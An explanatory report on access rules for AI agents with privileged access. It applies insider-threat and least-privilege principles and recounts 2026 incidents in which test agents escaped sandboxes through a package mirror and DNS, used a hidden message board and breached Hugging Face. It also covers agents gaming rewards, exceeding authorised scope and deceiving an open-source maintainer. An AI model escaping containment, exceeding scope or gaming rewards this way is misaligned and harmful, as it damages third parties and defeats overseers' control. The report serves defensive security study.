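# Access rules for AI systems with privileged network and physical access

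## What it means for an AI system to be an insider

Access rules for an AI system determine which machines, data and equipment it can use, and for how long. They matter most for agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them take actions as well as produce text, such as searching a database, changing a setting or opening a door. Agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other security agencies. An agent may hold privileged access, meaning permission to change systems, security settings or other users' rights.

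An AI agent with privileged access can do harm without breaking in. It could wipe the wrong disk, for example, using an account that its owner set up for it. Computer security specialists call people in this position insiders and have long experience of limiting the damage they can do. Much of that experience applies to agents, but some of it relies on the threat of firing the insider.

### How a model becomes an agent

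A language model by itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it turns some of that text into action, in a loop:

1. The software sends the model its task, along with a description of each tool it can call.
2. The model produces a proposed action, such as "restart machine 114".
3. The software reads the proposal and sends the command, together with a credential: a password, key or token that proves who is asking and unlocks permissions.
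4. The receiving system checks the credential and carries out the command.
5. The software passes the result back to the model, which proposes the next step.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes the same back-and-forth, in which an agent may fetch tools and information for its model several times. It points to the Model Context Protocol, a common format through which agents find and use outside tools, and to OAuth, the existing standard that the protocol uses for access tokens. Some systems can also start sub-agents to handle parts of a job.

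The fourth step makes the agent an insider. The receiving system gets a command and a valid token, but not the reasons for the command. The same command can result from a correct diagnosis, a misread ticket or a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page or email for the model to read. A written instruction to the model, such as "restart only machines that a ticket names", makes a bad proposal less likely at the second step but enforces nothing at the fourth. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to reach their objectives.

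### A maintenance agent in a data centre

In one hypothetical case, a company runs an agent that replaces failed drives and restarts servers in a hall of 200 machines. The agent takes its jobs from a ticket queue, where staff and monitoring software report faults. It can check a machine's health and restart it through a server-management interface, and it fetches updates from a package mirror, an in-house copy of the software packages that the machines install. It can also operate the locks on the machines' cages and the switches that cut power to a machine, and it directs a robot that replaces dead drives.

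Suppose the agent receives a ticket for a failed drive in machine 114. It confirms the fault through the management interface, unlocks the cage and sends the robot to replace the drive. It then locks the cage, restarts the machine, checks that the new drive responds and closes the ticket. Each system involved accepts the agent's commands because they come with valid credentials. The agent could also use the package mirror and the power switches, though the job requires neither.

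### Capability, permission and mission scope

People discussing agents often run together three different things. Capability is what the agent is able to do, given the skill of its model and the tools within reach. A permission is a technically enforced right to perform one kind of action on one resource. Mission scope is the task that the operator gave the agent, with the systems and actions the operator meant it to use. The maintenance agent shows how they come apart, if its restart credential covers the whole hall and its cage list has a gap:

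| Action | Able to do it? | Has permission? | Within mission scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart machine 114 after replacing its drive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restart machine 31, which no ticket names | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restart a machine in the next hall | Yes | No | No |
| Replace a drive in machine 87, which a ticket names but whose cage is missing from the agent's list | Yes | No | Yes |

The problem with machine 87 is a nuisance that someone will soon fix. Machine 31 is dangerous because only the agent's own behaviour prevents an unwanted restart.

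In an illustrative scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives an update agent write access across the file system so that it can install patches. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both. Security specialists call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them.

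Capability is the hardest of the three to pin down. The agencies warn that agents may chain tools together in sequences nobody anticipated, and that complex models can behave in ways their own developers did not foresee. A rule that rests on the agent not knowing how to do something is therefore a weak rule, and it gets weaker when the operator swaps in a better model. (The word also has an older technical sense. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), use "capability" for an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right of access, which is closer to a credential.)

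### Where the comparison with a human insider holds

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as "any person" who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes the threat as the possibility that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. Read literally, the definition of an insider excludes AI agents. But the definition of the threat includes the feature that matters for access rules, which is that an insider does harm using valid access. It also covers unwitting harm, so an organisation can treat an agent as an insider without first deciding whether it has intentions.

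Some of CISA's types of insider threat fit AI agents better than others. An agent that restarts the wrong server because it misread a ticket is much like the accidental insider, whose typical mistake is to send a sensitive document to the wrong address. An agent running on an outside supplier's model has something in common with the contractor, a third party who has some access without belonging to the organisation. The malicious insider type fits agents poorly because CISA explains malice by personal gain or grievance, and looking for either would be a poor way to identify an agent that is about to do damage.

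Official practice has not yet adopted the wider sense of "insider". CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, and SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive employees. The guide does not cover agents as a source of insider risk. Several security executives called that a gap, including Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, who warned that agents with broad, persistent permissions can act beyond their intended scope without any human intending it. His firm sells identity-security products and so has a commercial interest in the issue, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including CISA, had already written in May that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent as an insider threat. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) extends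 the idea to agents that are merely misdirected, and attributes the risk to their autonomy rather than to anyone's intent.

An AI system with privileged access most resembles a human insider in how hard it is to detect. Saltzer and Schroeder already wrote that the biggest complication of shared remote computers is that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user. The log entry for a harmful restart looks like the entry for a useful one, whether a person or an AI system sent the command.

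### Where it breaks down

The most obvious difference between an AI insider and a human one is speed. A technician who causes harm in the hall does so one machine at a time, with colleagues nearby. An agent can send restart commands to all 200 machines before anyone has read the first alert. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring.

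Insider risk increases with the number of agents. An operator can run many copies of one agent, and agents can start sub-agents that the people in charge cannot always see. Copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots. Using one copy to check another therefore adds less safety than a second person would, because people have different habits and one may catch a mistake that another makes.

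An AI agent also differs from a human insider in that it can't be held liable. Saltzer and Schroeder remark that a computer need not supply all of the protection itself, because "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" can supply some of it. Contracts help restrain staff, since a technician who opens a cage without cause can lose his job or end up in court, but an agent faces neither risk. Ignorance also protects less if the model's training has already covered the manuals. Electronic and physical controls therefore have to provide more of the protection against an agent than they do against people. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines the holder of a permission as "the unit of accountability", and the holder of a human account is normally also the person who answers for its use. An agent can hold a permission but can't answer for using it, so unless the company names a responsible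 person, nobody is accountable for what the agent does.

An agent can also respond to identical prompts with different actions, which the agencies attribute to randomness in the model, differences in its working context, and changes in its surroundings. This makes a record of good work, the usual basis for trust in a workplace, less reliable. Fifty clean drive replacements are some evidence that the fifty-first will go well, but weaker evidence of how the agent will handle an unusual ticket, or another drive replacement after a model update.

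Some differences favour the operator. A company can narrow an agent's permissions from one ticket to the next, and it can route every action through software that keeps a record. Few employees would accept either. The access rules for an agent can therefore be tighter than those for a trusted technician, and the differences described above make tighter rules necessary.

### Least privilege, safe defaults and zero trust

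Saltzer and Schroeder long ago set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, and one of them, least privilege, has become the foundation of access control. From the start, it held that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer privileged programs to interact in unwanted ways, and fewer to examine when a privilege is misused. In current practice, an agent should also have a permission only for as long as its task needs it. For the ticket on machine 114, the agent should therefore have access only to that machine's management interface, one cage lock and the robot, and only until the ticket closes.

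Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless a rule grants it. People will make mistakes in any list of access rules, but omissions are easier to notice in a list of what is allowed than in a list of what is forbidden. If the company lists what the agent may touch and forgets machine 87, the job stalls and someone notices. If it instead lists what the agent may not touch and forgets the power switches in the next hall, everything appears to work, possibly for years, until the agent uses one.

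A third principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, and suspicion of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer-support agent that violates this principle. The agent gets broad access at start-up and keeps relying on the stored approval. When an attacker compromises one of its components, the agent can still carry out sensitive account actions that should have required a fresh check each time.

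Zero trust applies the same thinking to whole networks. Older designs defended the perimeter, so an attacker who got through could move freely inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert et al., 2020), NIST's reference document on the subject, assumes that an attacker is already present. The system must verify who is making a request and whether they are authorized to make it, even if the request comes from inside the building or from a company-owned machine. This rule covers applications and other non-human entities as well as people. A command from the maintenance agent to a power switch in the same hall must therefore pass the same checks as a command from elsewhere.

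A zero trust system doesn't test whether a request serves the task. If the agent's credential covers all 200 machines, the system will approve a request to restart machine 31 whether or not the task requires it. The protection therefore depends on how well the permissions are written, and writing them is difficult when nobody can list in advance what the agent will need. Booth and colleagues asked the public, as an open question, how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable". Permissions for replacing a drive are easy to write because the steps are few and known. It is harder to write them for an agent told to "keep the hall running", and operators may be tempted to grant it every permission and see which ones it uses.

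### The position of the six agencies

On 1 May 2026, six security agencies from five countries published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The agencies were the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, CISA and the National Security Agency from the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest first asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the process may be safer.

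Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The guidance is not legally binding. It relies largely on illustrative scenarios rather than counts of real incidents, so it supports caution better than it supports any estimate of how often agents go wrong.

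The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to keep agents to low-risk work, but they also give detailed advice on human approval for high-impact actions, which an agent confined to low-risk work would never propose. The most likely explanation is that they are writing for organisations that have already given agents riskier work than the agencies advise. They do not define "low-risk", but they ask organisations to classify each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

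By those criteria, the maintenance agent is a mixed case. Reading a machine's health is fairly harmless, and replacing a failed drive is nearly as harmless, provided the robot pulls the right one. But the agencies list system resets among the actions where an error has serious consequences, and a power switch can take down a working machine. Restarting servers is half of what the company built the agent to do, but a company that followed the guidance strictly would not let it do so on its own authority.

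## How OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the fullest account, starts in the spring, when agents began to misuse a service they had permission to use. At almost every step after that, a stricter decision about access would probably have stopped the agents.

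The agents worked in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep an agent's actions away from other systems. Many tasks needed extra software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes contact a package mirror, much like the one in the maintenance agent's data centre. The mirror ran on Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. For many tasks the sandboxes had no internet connection, but the mirror had one because it had to download the packages. This created a transitive path, which is a route to a forbidden node through a permitted one. A node is any machine or service on a network that an agent can address.

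### A message board in the package service

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept trying and attempted to reach the files through the package service, one of the few tools it had. The attempt failed but left a stray file in the service. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file it could not reach and deliberately left a note in the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI intended to keep apart were communicating through the package service.

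The agents did not need a security flaw to do this. OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for the package service. OpenAI's timeline calls it a "reader" credential, but agents could use it to upload files as well as download packages. Under least privilege, each run would have had its own credential that allowed only downloads, and someone would have tested that limit.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the package service to reach the internet. Agents in another workload, which had permission to view web content through a separate service, found six publicly exposed Hugging Face user tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI had evidently let this web service pass on requests that changed other people's sites. A rule that allowed only reading and blocked any credential OpenAI had not issued would have prevented the agents from creating the repository.

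An internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May, but OpenAI went on training new models in the same environment, including the one that later did most of the damage. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary it published alongside the technical report. The missing rule is that anyone who sees unauthorised egress (network traffic leaving a protected environment) should have to tell someone who can withdraw the agents' access.

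### Administrator access in June

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it applies to its public products, to measure its models' full capabilities. On 26 June, agents taking the test used the shared credential and another flaw in the package service to obtain administrator rights. They then created their own administrator accounts, which gave them standing access, meaning permissions that stay valid when no task is using them. Over the following days, they also gained the ability to run their own commands on the service.

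OpenAI could have blocked access to the part of the service that contained the flaw, even though nobody knew about the flaw. An agent that downloads packages doesn't need the functions that issue new credentials, so a rule that allowed sandboxes only to download would have prevented agents from reaching the flaw. Separate credentials for each workload would also have helped, because nobody can withdraw a shared credential from one misbehaving run without cutting off the other workloads.

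The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something in the research environment was scanning the network for open services. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

This decision is the hardest in the case to defend, because the people who made it had the relevant facts. One possible explanation is that activity that looks like hacking seems normal in a hacking test, which is a reason to decide in advance when a run must stop. OpenAI could have had a rule that any run that uses the network outside its mission scope stops at once and restarts only under dual control, when two authorised people agree. Under that rule, the run would have ended two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face. Instead,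 the agents were interrupted only when they overloaded the package service and it went down late on 4 July.

### The repair and the restart

While restoring the service on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the message board. They had also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the parts of the service known to be vulnerable and restricted the kinds of request agents could send. They also reported the flaw to JFrog.

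These repairs closed the flaw that the agents had used but left the transitive path in place, so sandboxes could still reach the package service, which could still reach the internet. On 6 July, three attempts to contact outside addresses through the package service failed, which may have looked reassuring. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public website.

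Agents had a new message board by that afternoon. Removing the shared credential did not prevent this because the rebuilt service accepted some requests without any credential. On 9 July it issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires a check on every access, is meant to prevent this kind of gap.

Two rules would have stopped the escape. OpenAI could have copied the packages it needed onto a mirror with no internet connection, which would have removed the agents' path out even if the software still had flaws. It could also have delayed the restart until people or other agents had tried to get out in a test and failed. An offline mirror is less convenient because someone has to decide which packages to copy, but after discovering the breach, OpenAI removed the package service, Artifactory, from this research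 environment and managed without it.

On 9 July an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked this attempt, as designed, but the agent then reached the internet through the package service.

### Inside Hugging Face

The agents turned to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material about their test, including solutions. On 10 July one of them found 14 user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes to the platform, and posted them on the message board. OpenAI did not control these credentials. Their owners had exposed them, and Hugging Face still accepted them. Credentials that expired within hours, or that worked for only one dataset, would have been much less useful to the agents.

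On 11 July, agents uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in how Hugging Face's servers process files. The agents obtained some of the servers' production credentials and, later that day, ran commands on the servers. Hugging Face has to accept files from strangers, so the important decision was how much access to give the machines that open those files, and they had a great deal. One machine's credential unlocked a secret belonging to the company's access-management tool, which listed about 54 further destinations. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to holding administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. A rule that machines handling untrusted files hold no credentials for other systems would have contained the agents.

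By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 production workers (the servers that process datasets) and taken full control of at least one machine. They had also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging platform. ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Model Exploits Vulnerabilities to Compromise Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) reports more than 17,600 separate actions within four days, but this figure is less certain because ThreatCluster aggregates security news and OpenAI's technical report contains no such total.

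One of Hugging Face's permission limits worked. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models involved, obtained the temporary credentials of a production machine. It could use them to read information about that machine and the work running on it, but Hugging Face's systems denied it wider listings and stored secrets. Least privilege therefore limited what this agent could do after breaking in, but it did not stop the intrusion, because other agents held credentials that gave access to such secrets.

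Hugging Face's code-release process also kept the agents from changing its live software, though the evidence is weaker. An agent altered a private repository and proposed merging the change. Nobody merged it, and it never reached production. But OpenAI does not say whether a reviewer caught it, and the repository's automated checks had already run the agent's code.

### How the two companies found the connection

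Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took over a machine in OpenAI's research cluster and read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Some of these agents had regained administrator rights with a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left where others could read it. A rule that privileged accounts are suspended while people investigate alerts about them would have shortened the episode, as would a rule that any key an intruder may have copied is replaced.

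Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. On 20 July the responders contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Willison's favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking for a revocation that had already happened. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

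### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face and OpenAI agree on the main events but describe the agents' conduct differently. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping what it could do, with some caution. Fortune added that the models may not have regarded the work as cheating. The reasoning logs that OpenAI published in August contradict this, at least for some agents. One agent described its use of a leaked token as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others saw what was on the message board, called it unethical and declined to take part.

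OpenAI's two publications of 26 August also differ on why the agents broke in and on the early warnings. In the technical report, the company explains the intrusion mainly as an attempt to find answers online. In the summary, it adds that most agents already had the answer they needed and carried on because they wrongly believed the grading software would check how they had found it. The company wrote in the technical report that some of the early warnings "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the summary that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

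OpenAI also gave more detail over time about which models took part. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that OpenAI had said Astra, its next major model, was not involved. OpenAI later disclosed in its technical report that a different model from the same family was among the models that gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The two statements are compatible because OpenAI treats that activity as separate from the intrusion into Hugging Face, but a reader could easily have understood the earlier one more broadly.

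METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI systems, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report, focusing on how the agents used the message board to work together. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two organisations to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Their analysis is therefore an outside check on the agents' behaviour during the intrusion, but not on the sighting of the board in May, the decision of 27 June to let the run continue, or the repairs of early July. The public has only OpenAI's account of the most important access decisions, although much of what the company admits is unflattering to it.

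### What OpenAI changed

In the first days after the discovery, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely and cut most outbound traffic from the affected environment. According to its August post, it also paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then restored workloads one at a time. On 25 July it stopped all use of the research model behind most of the intrusion. It later halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release.

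The longer-term changes that OpenAI announced in August correspond fairly closely to the gaps in its earlier controls:

| Gap before the incident | Announced change |
|---|---|
| Sandboxes could reach the internet through the package service | No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work, apart from a cached web service where a task needs it |
| A flaw in one supporting service opened a way out | Stronger sandboxes, two independent layers of network control, and tighter limits on supporting services |
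| Earlier testing had missed the flaws in the package service | Regular attacks on the research environment by OpenAI's own models |
| No automated monitoring of the agents' reasoning in these tests | Such monitoring for all tool-using tests and reinforcement learning with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Staff let a run continue after an alert | Rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, with a pause if staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |
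| Agents kept working on tasks they could not complete | Training that rewards agents for stopping safely or asking for clarification |

Many of these measures were still planned or in progress when OpenAI announced them. OpenAI estimated that the new security controls would add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

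OpenAI claims that its August monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company had improved the system using what it learned from this incident, so detecting the same incident was an easy test. An alert also achieves little if the people who receive it can let the run continue, as they did on 27 June. Rules on who must stop a run are therefore at least as important as better monitoring.

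### The September incident

On 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI published these plans, another agent in training got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI had asked it to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post, and had given it an offline copy of the web to search. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes the incident, drawing on OpenAI's report.

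The search tool returned unrelated results, and the agent's attempts to query other search engines failed. It guessed that the question came from a published benchmark and looked for the answer in a stored copy, but didn't find it. It then tried to contact a public chatbot, but OpenAI's web proxy blocked the request. The environment also used DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and the DNS service could reach the public internet. The agent used a gap in that service's filtering to send a test question to an outside chatbot, and received an answer. It sent 18 more questions the same way, four of which asked how to get wider web access.

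The harm was far smaller than in July, and the agent broke into nobody's systems, but the access mistake was much the same. OpenAI had blocked the direct route but left a supporting service that could pass messages outside, even though its August plans covered indirect routes. Denying DNS lookups by default, except for a short permitted list, would have closed the gap, and OpenAI has since introduced this rule. It also added blocks at two independent layers and says either would have been enough.

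Monitoring worked better than it had in the summer. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the system detected the behaviour in under 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff became unsure whether it was supposed to stop at all. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI noted that its training process was already penalising this kind of behaviour. The agent did it anyway, which is a good reason not to count such training as an access control.

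OpenAI had justified the run by assuming that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. After the first assumption failed, the company paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences again by attacking them. It also decided not to resume training the model involved.

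### How the pause ended

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, six days after it published its incident report, and announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* says the models practise on an "offline world" of stored web pages. They can communicate only with authorised agents.

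The environment still has some outside connections that staff need for logging, measurement and authentication. Before announcing the restart, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack these defences. They found flaws in "almost every one" of the remaining connected services, each giving limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI says it has since patched its software and tightened the network limits. It is encouraging that OpenAI's testers found these flaws before an agent in training did, but the result also suggests that any service connected to both the environment and the outside is likely to contain a way through, and that it is safest to keep as few of these services as the work allows.

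Outside confirmation is still limited. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. It says it will restore wider internet access when its safeguards justify it, but has not explained what would meet that standard.

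## Why an AI system goes beyond its task

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that the attack was outside their task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the METR and Redwood analysis of the intrusion (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined a sample of the agents' written reasoning. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. The analysis found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the assignment.

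An agent can leave its mission scope even when it understands where the scope ends. Confusion about scope does cause some incidents, but so do tasks the agent cannot complete, training that rewarded shortcuts, outsiders who use the agent's authority, and administrators who keep adding permissions. Several of these causes often act together, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

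### How often agents leave their scope in tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that every model it had tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The institute counts an action as cheating if it serves the task's goal but is out of scope or explicitly forbidden. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

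A week later, one of the institute's own tests went wrong. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break into. Staff ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. They deliberately gave the agents access to the live internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

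| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several false identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI has found no resulting harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed similar behaviour on the same day as UK AISI.

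The table does not show that Mythos 5 goes beyond its task in a fifth of its runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The agents used internet access that UK AISI had given them, and none escaped from a sandbox.

On 28 September, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people install. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Nobody had asked for an attack, and the targets were out of scope. UK AISI used a pre-release version of Astra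 with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

OpenAI, by contrast, has said that in its own tests GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's safety document for Astra also describes the model as better at staying within its authorised scope. UK AISI and OpenAI tested the models in different situations, so their results are compatible. Completing an attack also takes skill, so a more capable model could try less often and still succeed more often. Access rules have to prevent completed attacks, which became more than four times as common in UK AISI's simulation.

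### Tasks the agent cannot complete

ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, has 898 tasks. OpenAI found that no model has ever solved 198 of them. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Some of the tasks were impossible. Each one asks the agent to break into a program through a specified flaw, but in some programs that flaw can't be used to break in. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that this is true of 30 to 40% of the programs. Only 22% of the tasks have not been solved by any model, so either the estimate is too high or models have passed some impossible tasks in a way the test was not supposed to allow.

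An agent with a solvable task stops when it finishes, but one with an impossible task runs out of legitimate ideas while it still has time left. In July, some agents in this position had several days left. They began looking for ways to cheat the scoring, and the package service was one of the few things they could reach. One agent acknowledged that the attack went beyond what its operator intended, but gave two reasons for carrying on: "task impossible, peers doing it."

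UK AISI came across the same problem by accident. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. A task that appears impossible seems to make rule-breaking more likely, but it isn't a necessary condition.

The data-centre agent also has a blocked task. It can't complete the ticket for machine 87 because the machine's cage is not on the agent's list. It could hand the ticket back, or it could cut the machine's power, which might stop the monitoring software from reporting a failed drive. Tighter permissions will block more tickets in this way, so an operator who tightens them should also give the agent an easy way to report that it is stuck, and should count such a report as a job done properly.

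### What training rewarded

In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. If the score depends only on the result, this also makes the model more likely to repeat any forbidden steps that led to a high score.

OpenAI found examples of this when it reviewed the training of the models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could send test inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. It found a flaw that gave it access to the copy, submitted the original code as its own work, and earned a reward. Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full administrator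 rights, which no browser needs, and used them to change the time. This also earned a reward.

OpenAI searched its models' written reasoning from past training for similar behaviour and found that cheating became more common over the runs that contributed to the incident. In one run used to train the research model that did most of the damage, agents increasingly probed infrastructure outside their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as passing on data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

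Most of the cheating was milder than this and involved finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history. OpenAI points out that users often want an agent to find shortcuts, so it is hard to decide which ones to penalise during training. The evidence that training caused the behaviour is fairly strong, but it comes from the company that did the training. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

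Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to probe their sandbox and end up on the message board. OpenAI had given its agents different allowances of reasoning tokens, the units of text in which a model works through a problem, some far larger than its products offer. A longer run gives an agent more chances to come across a way out, but hard tasks also take longer, so the effect of effort is difficult to separate from that of impossible tasks. In either case, a limit on how long the maintenance agent may work on one ticket would be a safety measure as well as a way to save money.

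OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to keep going and to work with other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on that model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model was not necessarily 19 times as likely to join in, because these shares also depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

### Boundaries that are unclear or wrong

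In UK AISI's test, the prompt listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of bounds. According to OpenAI, the agents also had access to the live internet, partly to download tools, but the prompt did not explain what they could and could not do with it. UK AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which aims to make them act as people intend, needed such an instruction. It now lists the omission among the possible causes.

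An agent in a hacking test may also be wrong about what is real. If the agent on Mythos 5 believed the project's maintainer was a character in the exercise, it misunderstood the boundary of the exercise. If it knew it was deceiving a real person, a clearer description of the exercise might not have stopped it. The evidence from UK AISI's analysis so far is mixed.

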